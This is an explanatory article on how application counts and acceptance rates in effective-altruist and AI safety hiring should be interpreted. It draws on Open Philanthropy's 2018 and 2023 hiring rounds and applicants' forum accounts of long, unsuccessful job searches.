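# Application Numbers and Acceptance Rates in Effective-Altruist and AI Safety Hiring

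## What application counts and acceptance rates measure

Since 2019, several organisations in effective altruism and AI safety have published how many people applied for their jobs or training places and how many they accepted. These figures have contributed to a long argument over whether the two fields have too many would-be workers or too few.

Effective altruism is a research field and a practical movement that aims to find the best ways of doing good and act on the findings. Scholars at Oxford University first formalised the idea. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it to problems such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics. AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence through policy and technical research. People from effective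 altruism helped start several AI safety groups and still fund much of the work, but AI safety employers also include AI companies and government bodies outside the movement.

An "EA organisation" is an employer that describes its mission in terms of effective altruism or has close ties to that community. Examples are the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the research group Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the community. Some of their openings are generalist roles, such as research analyst or operations associate, which require no specialist training. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually funded place for research or training, and a fellow still has to find a job afterwards. In AI safety, for example, MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lasts ten weeks, pays a stipend of $5,000 a month and has mentors from companies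 such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The phrase "talent gap" spread through the effective-altruist movement after 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Some readers took it to mean that a capable person would find work without much trouble. Many then applied and got nothing, including one applicant whose 2019 post about twenty applications without an offer was widely discussed. Meanwhile, employers kept reporting roles they could not fill. Nick (2026) raised the same puzzle in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to him to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials, so the field did not look neglected. He wondered whether the problems were short of workers at all, or whether everyone was applying for the same few jobs.

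### The rates

An acceptance rate is a fraction, and people quote it with different things above and below the line.

The application-level rate is the number of hires (or fellowship places) divided by the number of applications received, so someone who applies for four posts counts four times. The person-level rate is the share of distinct job-seekers who get any post over some period, such as a year. Each person counts once, however many applications they send. An employer can calculate its application-level rate from its own records, but calculating the person-level rate would require tracking the same people across employers.

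Offers and hires also differ, because some candidates decline offers. The offer rate is offers divided by applications, and the hire rate is accepted offers divided by applications. For a single hiring round, the hire rate equals the application-level rate.

Most employers select in stages, and the selection funnel is the number of candidates left after each one. In a hypothetical round, an employer receives 200 applications and invites 60 people to a work test, a short task resembling the job that they do remotely and the employer marks. Fifteen of them get an interview. Four go on to a work trial, a longer and usually paid period of actual or simulated work. Two receive offers and one accepts. The offer rate is 1% and the hire rate is 0.5%, but half the people who reached the trial got an offer. The acceptance rate could therefore be reported as 50% or 0.5%, depending on which stage the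 count starts from and whether it includes declined offers.

### One pool of people, many applications

The gap between the application-level and person-level rates follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose N people each make k applications for J jobs, every job goes to one of them, and nobody takes two. Employers together receive Nk applications and make J hires. So:

- application-level rate = J/(Nk)
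- person-level rate = J/N

If each person sends k applications, the person-level rate is k times the application-level rate. For example, if 100 people each apply for the same 20 jobs, employers receive 2,000 applications and make 20 hires, so the application-level rate is 1% and the person-level rate is 20%. The table keeps the number of people and jobs fixed and changes only how many applications each person sends, assuming applications are spread evenly across the jobs.

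| Applications per person | Total applications | Applications per job | Application-level rate | Share of people placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 500 | 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 1% | 20% |

In the bottom row there are five people for every job, but each employer sees 100 candidates for one post and may well conclude that the ratio is 100 to one.

When everyone applies for everything, k equals J and the application-level rate becomes 1/N, which doesn't depend on the number of jobs. If the openings double from 20 to 40 and the same 100 people apply for all of them, the application-level rate and each employer's acceptance rate stay at 1%, while the share of people placed rises from 20% to 40%.

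The model assumes that employers fill every post, but in a single round with no second offers they might not. *The Matching Function* (2026), a paper in labour economics, starts from the observation that a person's chance of finding work is one minus the chance of receiving no offers. With V vacancies this is 1 − (1 − pφ)^V, where p is the probability that the person applies for a given vacancy and φ is the probability that the vacancy's offer then goes to that person. In the example, V is 20. If everyone applies everywhere and employers choose at random, p is 1 and φ is 1/100, so the chance is about 18.2%. This is 1.8 percentage points lower than if every post were filled, because some people receive more than one offer and can take only one. The offer rate is still 1%, but the hire rate falls to 0.91% unless employers go back to their next choice.

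A larger simplification is that the model treats people as interchangeable. J/N is an average, and it can combine people who get work at the first attempt with others who never will. The programmer Joel Spolsky illustrated this on his blog, Joel on Software (2005), with an example in which the worst 199 of a million programmers apply for every job and never get one, while each of the others gets the first job they apply for. Every employer receives 200 résumés, hires one person and believes it has hired from the top 0.5%. It has actually hired from the top 99.98%, because the same 199 people apply to every employer. Spolsky admitted that he was exaggerating a lot, and his example doesn't show that rejected applicants in any real field are bad at the work. It does show that an employer cannot infer from a low acceptance rate how good its hires are compared with everyone who does that kind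 of work.

k is not constant either. As the effort of one more application approaches zero, people apply for as many posts as they can and congest the market, according to *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026). Part of any fall in acceptance rates over the years may therefore reflect easier applying, with no change in the number of people or jobs. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (Weinberg and Zou, 2016) models a market in which applying takes effort, so an application signals that the applicant wanted that post enough to make the effort. Easier applications give employers more people to choose from but weaken that signal, and in some settings both sides end up worse off.

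### Many applicants and an empty post

A low acceptance rate can make the market look harsher for job-seekers than it is. It can also hide an employer's difficulty in finding suitable candidates. Suppose an organisation advertises a specialist post and receives 300 applications. It reads them all, tests the best applicants, and finds nobody who could do the job. The application-level acceptance rate is zero, so from outside the round looks extremely competitive, even though the employer had no suitable candidate to hire.

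This employer has both an applicant surplus and unmet demand. An applicant surplus means that more people seek a kind of post than there are posts of that kind, and a count of distinct applicants can provide partial evidence of one. Unmet demand is work that an employer would pay for but cannot get done because it finds nobody suitable. Establishing unmet demand requires knowing whether the post stayed empty and why, and an application count shows neither.

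*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring across the field, reports that many generalist openings draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. This claim is based on anecdotal information, and an employer's expectations may not match what the job requires.

Ordinary labour markets show the pattern on a far larger scale. The UK government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024 UK report* draws on telephone interviews with 22,712 employers, who described 37% of their vacancies as hard to fill. Employers cited the quality of applicants for 53% of those hard-to-fill vacancies and a low number of applicants for 32% (they could give more than one reason). A narrower category, the "skill-shortage vacancy", covers those that are hard to fill because applicants lack skills, experience or qualifications. According to the report, even a high number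 of these need not mean that the local labour market lacks the skill, since people who have it may not want the job at that pay or under those conditions.

Unmet demand, then, is always relative to a wage. An employer that does not offer more sometimes does not really want the person, but raising pay can also be expensive. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018) gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh. It spends a full extra salary on the existing ten, so hiring the newcomer costs about twice the old salary. Even then, candidates who are not much motivated by money may not come.

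A cause can also need work that no employer is offering to pay for. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, argued in a reply to Siobhan Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025) that even if the movement has enough people, the problems it works on do not. That may well be true of pandemics or animal welfare, but job-seekers can apply only for the work that employers are offering to pay for.

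### What "talent-constrained" can mean

An organisation or cause is talent-constrained, in the broad sense, if it would gain more from additional suitable people than from additional money. 80,000 Hours gave a more exact definition, which several organisations sometimes used. Under it, an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by "earning to give" (working elsewhere and donating part of the pay). Neither definition depends on the number of applicants, so an employer that receives 500 applications for a post can still be talent-constrained.

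80,000 Hours noted that the exact version has an odd result. An organisation looking for a good community organiser counts as more talent-constrained than one looking for a good chief operating officer, even if each hire would add the same value, because the officer could earn a great deal in business and the organiser would usually have less to donate. Organisations can also be limited by something other than money or people. Several told 80,000 Hours in its 2018 survey that neither was holding them back.

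In everyday use, the term covers at least three complaints. The simplest is that a field has too few people. A surplus of applicants for a type of job is strong evidence against this complaint, at least for that type of job, if the surplus remains after accounting for repeat applications.

More often, the complaint is about a shortage of a particular skill. By late 2018, 80,000 Hours had concluded that fields are rarely short of talent in general and that it was clearer to name the kind of person missing. Its examples from AI included machine-learning researchers who understood the alignment problem (how to make AI systems behave as people intend) and operations staff able to run a nonprofit of under 50 people. Narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a shortage of this kind is a reason to expect most applicants to be rejected. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical application process accepts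 1–10% of applicants, and an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3–30%. A 3% acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how keen the employer was to hire.

The remaining complaint is that organisations have too little capacity to assess candidates or to manage them once hired. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes fellowships with thousands of applications per intake, whose reviewers have very little time for each. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* adds that some applicants now use AI to prepare their submissions. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025, describes management as the tighter limit. It reports that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the work suffers, even where there is money to pay more of them, so organisations hire only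 people who need little supervision and turn away juniors they might otherwise have trained. These were impressions from interviews, mostly about technical research, and MATS Research has a stake in the matter as a training body.

More applicants would do little for an organisation in that position except give it more applications to read. Limited management capacity was one of the two answers Barnes gave Nick in 2026. The other was that people with great credentials often lack the particular skills and background a role requires. Nick accepted that growing an organisation is hard, but he thought that in that case "talent" was the wrong word for the bottleneck. He asked why, if coordination was stopping these organisations from hiring, they and their funders were not putting more money into middle managers, onboarding and training.

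## Open Philanthropy's hiring rounds of 2018 and 2023

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker whose staff choose causes, look for promising projects within them and recommend how much to give. It launched in 2014, with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as its main funder (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Staff wrote at some length about two of its hiring rounds, one in 2018 for research analysts and one in 2023 for people to work on AI and pandemics.

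Open Philanthropy probably did not reject applicants in 2018 for lack of money. Karnofsky (2019) reports in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organisation made well over $100 million in grants that year and had decided to hold more money in reserve until it was surer of its priorities.

### The 2018 research analyst round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised posts for generalist research analysts, who might review medical studies, follow up on old grants or work on philosophical questions about how to compare causes. While applications were open, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, took questions from the public in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* (2018). He said the hiring was more about having a strong team several years later than about making better grants in the next couple of years, and that new analysts would get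 a lot of training and mentoring. One person told him they had applied the day before, after hearing that the organisation was talent-constrained.

The main account of the 2018 round is *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (March 2019) by Luke Muehlhauser, who managed the round. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and Open Philanthropy invited the best of them to a three-month in-person trial.

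Staff described the tests in more detail in Karnofsky's question-and-answer thread. The first was a timed test with two questions. Open Philanthropy had originally put it in the job advertisement, then moved it after the résumé screen so that applying would take less effort. For the second test, applicants wrote up conversation notes. For the third, which followed a short call with staff, they wrote an internal case for a grant. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for the second and third tests.

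The trial began in September 2018 with 12 people. They received a salary, health insurance and help with housing and moving, and anyone who got no offer at the end received three months' severance pay. Nearly all worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, and each did at least one more project closer to what they might specialise in. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12. It also hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were so good.

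| Group | People | Share of the previous group |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | total not given | – |
| Very strong résumé and apparent agreement with the mission | more than 100 | unknown |
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 | unknown |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | 29% |
| Took part in the trial | 12 | 71% |
| Hired | 5 (4 trialists and 1 without a trial) | 33% of trialists |

The upper rows of the table are less precise than the lower ones. Muehlhauser writes that "more than a hundred" résumés impressed him, but he doesn't give the number of applicants who passed the screen or say whether all 58 of the best test performers came from that group. The table can be used to calculate a hire rate but not an offer rate, because he counts only hires.

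The most obvious gap is the first row, because the retrospective doesn't give the total number of applicants. When someone asked Karnofsky during the round what proportion would drop out at each stage, the organisation replied that it was still finding out. The closest thing to a total is in a 2019 comment under *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, the post about twenty applications without an offer. The commenter, another applicant who had reached a second interview for a research role at Open Philanthropy, wrote of "the many hundreds of people who applied" but didn't say where the figure came from.

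The withdrawal rate is weak evidence that more than 400 people applied, which would fit "many hundreds". According to Muehlhauser, fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew at any point. Seventeen people received trial invitations and 12 took part, so if the person hired without a trial was one of the 17, four invitees never started. If those four withdrew, they would be under 1% of applicants only if more than 400 people had applied. However, they may not have counted as withdrawals, since they could have postponed, for example.

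The exact number of applicants is unknown, but more than 100 people applied and five got jobs, so the application-level acceptance rate was below 5%. It would be 1.25% with 400 applicants and 0.5% with 1,000.

### Why only five

Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of available and interested people was strong, but that Open Philanthropy's ability to assess and deploy them was weak. The organisation could not yet take on most of even the strongest applicants.

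Part of the trouble was that much of the work the new analysts would do, such as judging the results of past grants or checking the assumptions behind the choice of causes, was work Open Philanthropy had not done before. Staff had no finished examples to show trialists, and they had not had time to write enough guides and training materials. Muehlhauser thought completing those could take years. In the meantime, the trialists had little idea what good work looked like or how staff would judge theirs. They also told the organisation that the trial was more stressful than it had realised.

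Work that nobody has defined is also hard to test for. In most cases staff could not tell who suited the job until roughly two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could tell much sooner than four to six weeks in, even with candidates who had passed every earlier stage. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to Open Philanthropy, had supplied some of the remote tests after refining them over several years. He considered those fairer and more reliable, but less like the job. The new test, which simulated evaluating a grant, was more like the job but may have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas.

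Even the tests he preferred had problems. The conversation notes exercise, which GiveWell also used, had no time limit, only a note that people had historically spent two to eight hours on it. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes spending 22 hours on this round before being rejected, 16 of them on that exercise. Three other people reported spending 8, 16 and 24 hours on it. Scores on an untimed test depend partly on how much free time applicants have. Muehlhauser replied that leaving out the limit was an oversight and that he had now added one.

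Karnofsky had told applicants that the new analysts were a long-term investment, people the organisation would train. The trial did not match this description well. It gave candidates a chance to show "immediate strong fit", and the training materials that might have helped the others did not exist yet. Someone who would have become a good analyst after a year of teaching could easily have failed it. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people he had turned away could excel at Open Philanthropy in the future. The organisation offered to put some of the strongest in touch with other employers, but he expected it to be several months before he knew how many had been hired as a result.

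### The false-negative argument

In the 2019 forum discussion, someone described how painful it is to wonder whether rejection just means that a perfect meritocracy has correctly filtered out the weak. Muehlhauser replied that he was sure Open Philanthropy's process was not a perfect meritocracy. He thought it probably had a high false negative rate, and that lowering that rate would let many more unsuitable people through.

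His reason was that staff learned very little from a medium or low score on the third-stage test. They thought somebody who scored really well had a decent chance of being a good fit, but people could do badly for many reasons that had nothing to do with the job. Finding out which of the lower scorers were suitable would have taken both sides an unrealistic amount of time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people take the test and 30 of them would do the job well. Fifteen people score high, and 12 of them are suitable. The other 85 include 18 suitable people, but their scores don't distinguish them from the unsuitable ones. An employer that advances only the high scorers therefore advances three unsuitable people and rejects 18 suitable ones, or 60% of the suitable applicants.

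The employer could lower its pass mark and take the next 40 people as well. If scores in this range don't help predict who is suitable, about eight of the 40 will be. False negatives would then fall from 18 to 10, but false positives would rise from three to 35, and the employer would have 55 people to examine more closely instead of 15. Open Philanthropy did this closer examination through a three-month trial, and after running one for 12 people, it did not want to run another on that scale soon.

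A better test would avoid the trade-off by giving more suitable candidates high scores without also raising the scores of unsuitable ones. Muehlhauser's team was trying to build one and had hired contractors to try out new versions. He found that designing a test for such a loosely defined job was harder than one might think.

The argument has two limits. Muehlhauser counted as a false negative anyone who would have been a strong fit with three months of training, whereas the term usually means someone who could have done the job without it. He also had no measurement of the rate, because Open Philanthropy never saw the rejected applicants do the work. "Probably high" is his judgement from reading their tests, though the fact that it reflects badly on his own hiring process is some reason to take it seriously.

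He also said Open Philanthropy did not mind getting more applications, because staff could reject a larger share at each stage if they could not process them all. Pass rates in a round like this therefore depend partly on how many hours staff have for marking, as well as on how good the candidates are.

### Where the best applicants came from

The organisation advertised widely, through the 80,000 Hours podcast, social media, university departments and personal messages. Muehlhauser found that 90% of the 58 people who did best on the work tests had found the advertisement through multiple sources in the organisation's existing networks. None had found it through "cold" outreach to strangers.

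This could mean that people already close to effective altruism were better suited to the work. But he doesn't break down where all the applicants came from, so we can't tell whether outsiders did badly or hardly applied. The grant test may also have favoured people who already knew the ideas, as people in an existing network would. Staff marked the tests blind, which would prevent favouritism towards friends but wouldn't remove that advantage.

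He also estimated which applicants "plausibly" would not have applied without direct encouragement from Open Philanthropy, meaning there was at least a 25% chance that they would not have. They made up 26% of the 58 best test performers, seven of the 17 people invited to the trial, and three of the five hires. Five hires is a small sample, and staff presumably encouraged people they already thought were promising. Even so, the round might have missed more than half of its eventual hires, despite its many hundreds of applicants, if staff had only waited for applications.

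About 40% of all applicants said they would need a visa to work in the United States, compared with 30% of the 58. An applicant who needed a visa was therefore roughly two-thirds as likely to reach the top group as one who didn't. Karnofsky had said he didn't expect visa needs to be a major factor in who advanced, and the retrospective doesn't explain the difference. It says that in 2018 the organisation found it fairly difficult to get visas for promising applicants, though it had made substantial progress by the time of writing. So the organisation may have been legally unable to hire some of the people it wanted.

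### The 2023 round

In April 2019 Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was running another hiring round for research analysts, this time without a public advertisement and with far fewer trials. A private round like that adds nothing to the public record of applications, however many people the employer considers.

By 2023 the organisation was much larger. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that staff numbers had more than doubled in two years, to about 110, and that annual giving had nearly doubled, to more than $750 million. Announcing its autumn round, Open Philanthropy (2023) said that over 30 people had joined so far that year, whereas in 2018 it had taken most of a year to hire five research staff. The comparison is rough, since the 2023 figure covers all jobs and the organisation also hired operations staff in 2018, but it had clearly become better at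 taking on staff.

The 2023 round opened on 29 September and offered more than 20 roles on the teams working on global catastrophic risks, mainly dangerous AI and pandemics. Most were in grantmaking, and others were in research or operations. Applicants could apply for any number of roles with a single form. This makes the counts harder to compare with those of other employers, because someone interested in five roles may be counted as one applicant here and as five applications elsewhere.

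In October, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) took questions from the public about the round in *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"). One person asked how many people were likely to apply for the AI jobs, and staff replied that the technical AI safety team had 53 applicants so far across all its roles, and the AI governance team, which funds work on policy, had about twice as many. They noted that many people apply close to the deadline, which Open Philanthropy later extended from 9 to 27 November. The thread gives neither a final total nor a number of hires, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated.

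The technical team was advertising four roles at the time, which comes to about 13 people per role if each applied for only one. One of the four, an executive assistant post, needed much less technical skill. That was not many candidates for an employer that one questioner in the thread called the Harvard of effective-altruist organisations.

### Was the pool deep, and was the bar too high?

Another questioner assumed that the jobs would be extremely competitive and that the top applicants would therefore be about equally good. If so, it would make little difference whether the person offered a job took it or left it to the next-best applicant.

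Eli Rose, who worked on the team that makes grants to bring more people into the field, disagreed. He wrote in the *AMA* thread that in his team's earlier rounds, it had often seemed that nobody would have been hired without the top one to three candidates. He had also seen rounds end without a hire. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed, but said that in some cases losing those candidates would have meant significantly fewer hires rather than none.

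Rose acknowledged that this might seem strange and that Open Philanthropy might be making a mistake. His "unconfident best-guess" was that its hiring bar had been somewhat too high in the past. He thought this was partly due to uncertainty about strategy, because a team that doesn't know what it will be doing next year wants people who can do many different things, and fewer candidates qualify. He also doubted that the applicant pool was extremely deep. He expected the technical safety roles to attract far fewer people than comparable research jobs at AI companies, partly because fewer suitable people had heard of them and partly because the pay was lower.

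The people who gave these answers were trying to recruit, and telling readers that a good candidate is hard to replace can encourage them to apply. But the admission about the bar doesn't serve that purpose, and the reports of rounds with no hire are claims about events the staff had witnessed.

The gap between the top few candidates and everyone else could reflect a difference in ability or in how much the employer knows about each candidate. If a high score is good evidence of ability and a middling score is almost no evidence, as Muehlhauser described in 2019, the fourth-best candidate will look much riskier than the third even when the two are equally able. Rose specified that the difference in quality was as judged by Open Philanthropy. His account is equally consistent with a shortage of suitable people and with a continuing weakness in the tests.

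Pay gives some support to the first reading, since employers with more good candidates than they can use don't usually need to raise it. A questioner in the thread pointed out that other nonprofits offered technical safety researchers up to about $400,000 a year, well above Open Philanthropy's range. Philip Zealley of the recruiting team explained that the organisation normally aimed for the 75th percentile in a salary survey of large foundations and did not try to match finance or technology companies. But he accepted the point about safety researchers. Open Philanthropy had moderately raised the advertised pay for some technical roles and was planning a separate pay scale for them.

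### The work that went undone

Open Philanthropy said in the announcement that the teams "feel pinched". It said they had turned down potentially promising grants because nobody had time to investigate them, and were probably spending tens of millions of dollars less well than they could have with more time to think.

The technical AI safety team was the most extreme case. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) wrote that until the week before, she had been the only person working mainly on technical AI safety grants. The biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each, and the team Rose worked on had eight. Cotra had recommended about $25 million in grants the previous year and a similar amount so far in 2023, and thought the figure could easily double or more with more staff. She had not had time to open an application form for grant-seekers or to get to know academics who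 might work on safety.

Open Philanthropy had not been trying to hire for some of the period, so none of this proves that it could not find suitable people. Muehlhauser, who by now led the AI governance team, explained in the *AMA* thread that for a few years he had been too unsure of the strategy to hire anyone into a job that might soon disappear. He now considered that a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021 at the latest. He eventually made three hires through about two private rounds, but the team was still overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities.

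Cotra's technical team does seem to have had a real shortage of interested people, made worse by changes of leadership. Its earlier grantmakers had left for other work, and Muehlhauser said it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to fund research when they could be doing it themselves. Cotra had moved into grantmaking only in late 2022. She spent her first months dealing with projects left without money by the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a large effective-altruist funder. She began hiring soon afterward.

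### Surplus or shortage

The 2018 round had a surplus of applicants, with more than a hundred people with very strong résumés competing for what turned out to be five jobs. Whether there was also a surplus of hireable people depends on whether they had to be ready immediately or could be trained first. Few could do the work immediately with the help then available, or at least few could prove it. Many more might have managed with proper training, and Muehlhauser evidently thought so.

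The shortage on the employer's side is easier to establish. If Open Philanthropy had received twice as many strong applications in 2018, it would still have had no finished examples to show people and no quicker way of finding out who suited the job. On Muehlhauser's account, it could have hired more of the same applicants if it had had good training materials and reliable tests. He does not say how many analysts the organisation had hoped to find, so hiring five may or may not have been a disappointment, but the limit he describes was the organisation's own capacity.

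The 2023 evidence fits this account less well. Open Philanthropy had shown that it could absorb dozens of new people a year and had work for them, but its hiring staff said there was often nobody acceptable after the first few candidates. For the technical safety jobs, the modest number of applicants and the rise in pay suggest that suitable people were scarce. The thread contains less evidence about the other roles. Setting the bar too high would also produce near-empty shortlists, and Rose thought that was part of the explanation.

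In its 2023 announcement, Open Philanthropy argued that a grantmaker who correctly stops a worthless $200,000 grant does as much good as someone who gives the funder another $200,000. It therefore thought its grantmakers had probably achieved more than most people who were earning to give to the same causes. This comparison is close to the one in 80,000 Hours' exact definition of a talent-constrained organisation. However, it is an employer's estimate of the value of its own staff, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had no quantitative analysis to support it.

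Two years later, the organisation was still short of grantmakers. Open Philanthropy (2025) was recruiting for the technical safety team at all levels of seniority, and a later job page from Coefficient Giving said that limited grantmaker capacity forced the team to triage promising proposals aggressively. But the team also had far more work, as its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to a projected $130 million or more in 2025, so the continuing vacancies don't show that the 2023 round failed to find anyone.

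## The 2019 post about twenty applications without an offer

In February 2019, while Open Philanthropy was still writing up its 2018 hiring round, an applicant it had rejected published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The applicant had made 20 applications in 12 months and received no offer. They used a pseudonym so that future employers outside the movement wouldn't find the post with a quick search.

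The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications as a student. They also knew several people in the top 5% of demanding courses who had applied for at least five positions in the movement and failed every time.

All 20 positions were in longtermism (work aimed at improving the long-term future), in building the movement, or in "meta" work such as grantmaking. None was in global health or animal welfare, and the applicant warned that things might be different there.

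### Where 298 hours went

The post lists the stage each application reached and the hours it took. Sorted by outcome, the list looks like this:

| Outcome | Applications | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection for a post at the final stage | 5 | 99 |
| Rejection for a post at an earlier stage | 9 | 123 |
| Refusal of a research grant | 1 | 40 |
| Employer hired nobody | 1 | 10 |
| No reply | 1 | 1 |
| Applicant did not finish the process | 3 | 25 |
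| Total | 20 | 298 |

Fifteen of the twenty applications were rejected outright, including one for an Open Philanthropy grant rather than a job. One employer hired nobody and another never replied; the applicant had approached both on their own initiative. Of the three unfinished applications, one ended over visa problems, and the applicant decided against a final work test or trial in the other two. The five final-stage rejections include one after an interview that the applicant only thought was the last.

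The hours add up to about seven and a half 40-hour weeks, in line with the applicant's estimate of seven to eight. They cover work tests, personal statements, interview preparation and half of all travel time. The applicant guessed that the total would roughly double if it included finding positions, choosing between them and looking into visas. Employers paid the applicant for some of their time in four of the 20 processes.

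Five applications took 176 of the 298 hours. The longest, for the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, took 50 hours, including 30 on a research proposal. A commenter pointed out that the processes were probably long because the applicant was a strong candidate, and weaker candidates drop out before the time-consuming stages.

Most of the employers that took the applicant to the last stage gave them feedback, but those that rejected them earlier usually didn't. Employers usually said that the applicant was good enough to hire but someone else was better. If this is accurate, some of these employers had more hireable candidates than openings. But people tend to be kind to someone they have just rejected after a two-day trial, so the praise is weaker evidence than it sounds. The more specific criticisms were different every time.

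### Why the applicant expected an offer

The applicant had believed that EA organisations were desperate for people and that getting a job at one would be easy. They took the blame for this, but said it was an easy impression to get, even though they had attended several EA conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice. They summed up the message they felt they were getting after 20 applications as "we meant capable people. Not you." They stressed that nobody had literally said this.

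Advisers also encouraged the applicant. The applicant had asked ten well-informed people to rank the same list of career options, and six put the research analyst job at Open Philanthropy first. They agreed much less about the other options, which were management at an EA organisation, biosecurity, and a master's degree in machine learning. More than one person also seriously encouraged the applicant to try for chief operating officer at Open Philanthropy, a post that went to someone who had led operations for Hillary Clinton's election campaign. Staff at EA organisations, some of them senior, were surprised to hear that other organisations had turned the applicant down.

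The applicant also received personalised invitations to apply, and took the first ones to mean that they were halfway to a job. A friend announced news that was "not really a job offer" but "really close", which turned out to be a well-written invitation that the applicant had received too. Muehlhauser replied that almost all of Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised, and that its hiring committee was now discussing the problem.

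Convenience also played a part, because job openings at EA organisations arrived by email, whereas finding a good biosecurity employer meant researching a large and unfamiliar field. Doing well in a few rounds then encouraged the applicant to continue. The applicant thought that, had they known the odds, they would have applied for a few of these jobs while also looking for work in biosecurity.

The applicant asked employers to publish how many people had applied last time, how many had received a personalised invitation, and how long the process would take, including a worst case. The number of past applicants would give only the average odds, and someone who has already passed two work tests has a much better chance. Another commenter therefore suggested publishing the chance of success at each stage.

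The applicant also wanted employers to enforce time limits on work tests with software. They had once decided not to apply for a job because its test relied on candidates to time themselves. They didn't want to cheat, expected that somebody else would, and thought they needed an outstanding result to have a chance.

### Other applicants' records

Several people replied with logs of their own. Max Daniel, who had left a job at the Effective Altruism Foundation in 2018, had spent about 101 hours on seven applications that year. Three led to offers, three to rejections, and he withdrew from one. One offer was for a six-week internship and another was for a short, volunteer-run AI safety event that paid only expenses. The third was for the Research Scholars Programme, a full-time fixed-term position, after 30 hours' work on the application. His success rate was three in seven or one in seven,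 depending on whether the internship and the event count.

Daniel's count of 101 hours excludes the 175 hours he spent studying machine learning, which he thought useful anyway, and a trip to San Francisco for career advice. The trip cost him $1,000 to $5,000, or 10% to 50% of his readily available money. He wrote that he could invest so much only because he had savings and could always move back in with his parents.

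Aaron Gertler applied for about ten roles over roughly five months in 2018. He got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism and also had an offer from an AI research centre. He estimated that the process took about 70 hours, for which employers paid him $1,530, plus a 60-hour trial at the Centre that paid about $1,500. The trial was less risky than most because there were about as many open positions as people on trial. Open Philanthropy had referred him to the Centre, and without that referral he wouldn't have applied for most of these roles.

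An anonymous graduate of one of the world's top ten or so universities had made over 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. For years, well-informed people had fully expected them to work for an EA organisation. They said the rejections had made their depression and anxiety worse, and they no longer thought of themselves as part of the movement. Another commenter blamed a year and a half of severe depression on trying to get into EA work. They added that an employer with well-off staff may not realise that a two-week trial forces some candidates to quit their jobs.

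Commenters disagreed about whether the applicant's year was unusual. Gertler wrote that Open Philanthropy's process took about as long as one he had gone through at a hedge fund, and that the hedge fund hadn't paid him. A former teacher replied that applying for a job had normally taken four to eight hours, both for teaching jobs and for their spouse's software jobs. Someone else mentioned academics who apply for more than 50 professorships, which can easily take 100 hours.

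### How far most applicants get

The people who posted logs had mostly got past the early stages. Figures from employers show what happens to everyone else. Charity Science, a nonprofit in the movement, supplied a breakdown in the thread:

| Last stage reached | Share of applicants | Hours spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| CV and cover letter | 50% | 3 |
| First interview | 20% | 5 |
| First test task | 15% | 10 |
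| Second interview | 5% | 12 |
| Second test task | 5% | 17 |
| Two-month paid trial, no job | 2.5% | 337 |
| Two-month paid trial, then hired | 2.5% | 337 |

This is a hire rate of one in 40. To fill one post, 40 applicants would spend a total of about 252 hours before the trial, and half of them would stop after three hours. The percentages are rough, and Charity Science didn't say how many people or rounds they covered. The hours are even rougher. Charity Science first estimated one hour for the CV and cover letter, based on asking roughly four people who had got jobs there, and raised it to three after commenters objected.

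The Effective Altruism Foundation published a much fuller account of its 2018 round, *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round*. The foundation received 66 applications for two posts, an operations analyst and a research analyst. (A commenter in the 2019 thread gives the number as 68.) Sixteen people took work tests, ten had interviews and four did a trial week. Two applicants (3%) got offers, and a third got an extended trial.

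In the first stage of that round, everyone had to submit a CV, answer 13 questions at up to 1,000 characters each and take a 40-minute intelligence test. The Foundation concluded that the form was too long. It rejected about three-quarters of the applicants at this stage, more than it had expected, because the typical candidate was a worse fit than expected, though the best were better. Two of the four people given a trial had needed persuading to apply.

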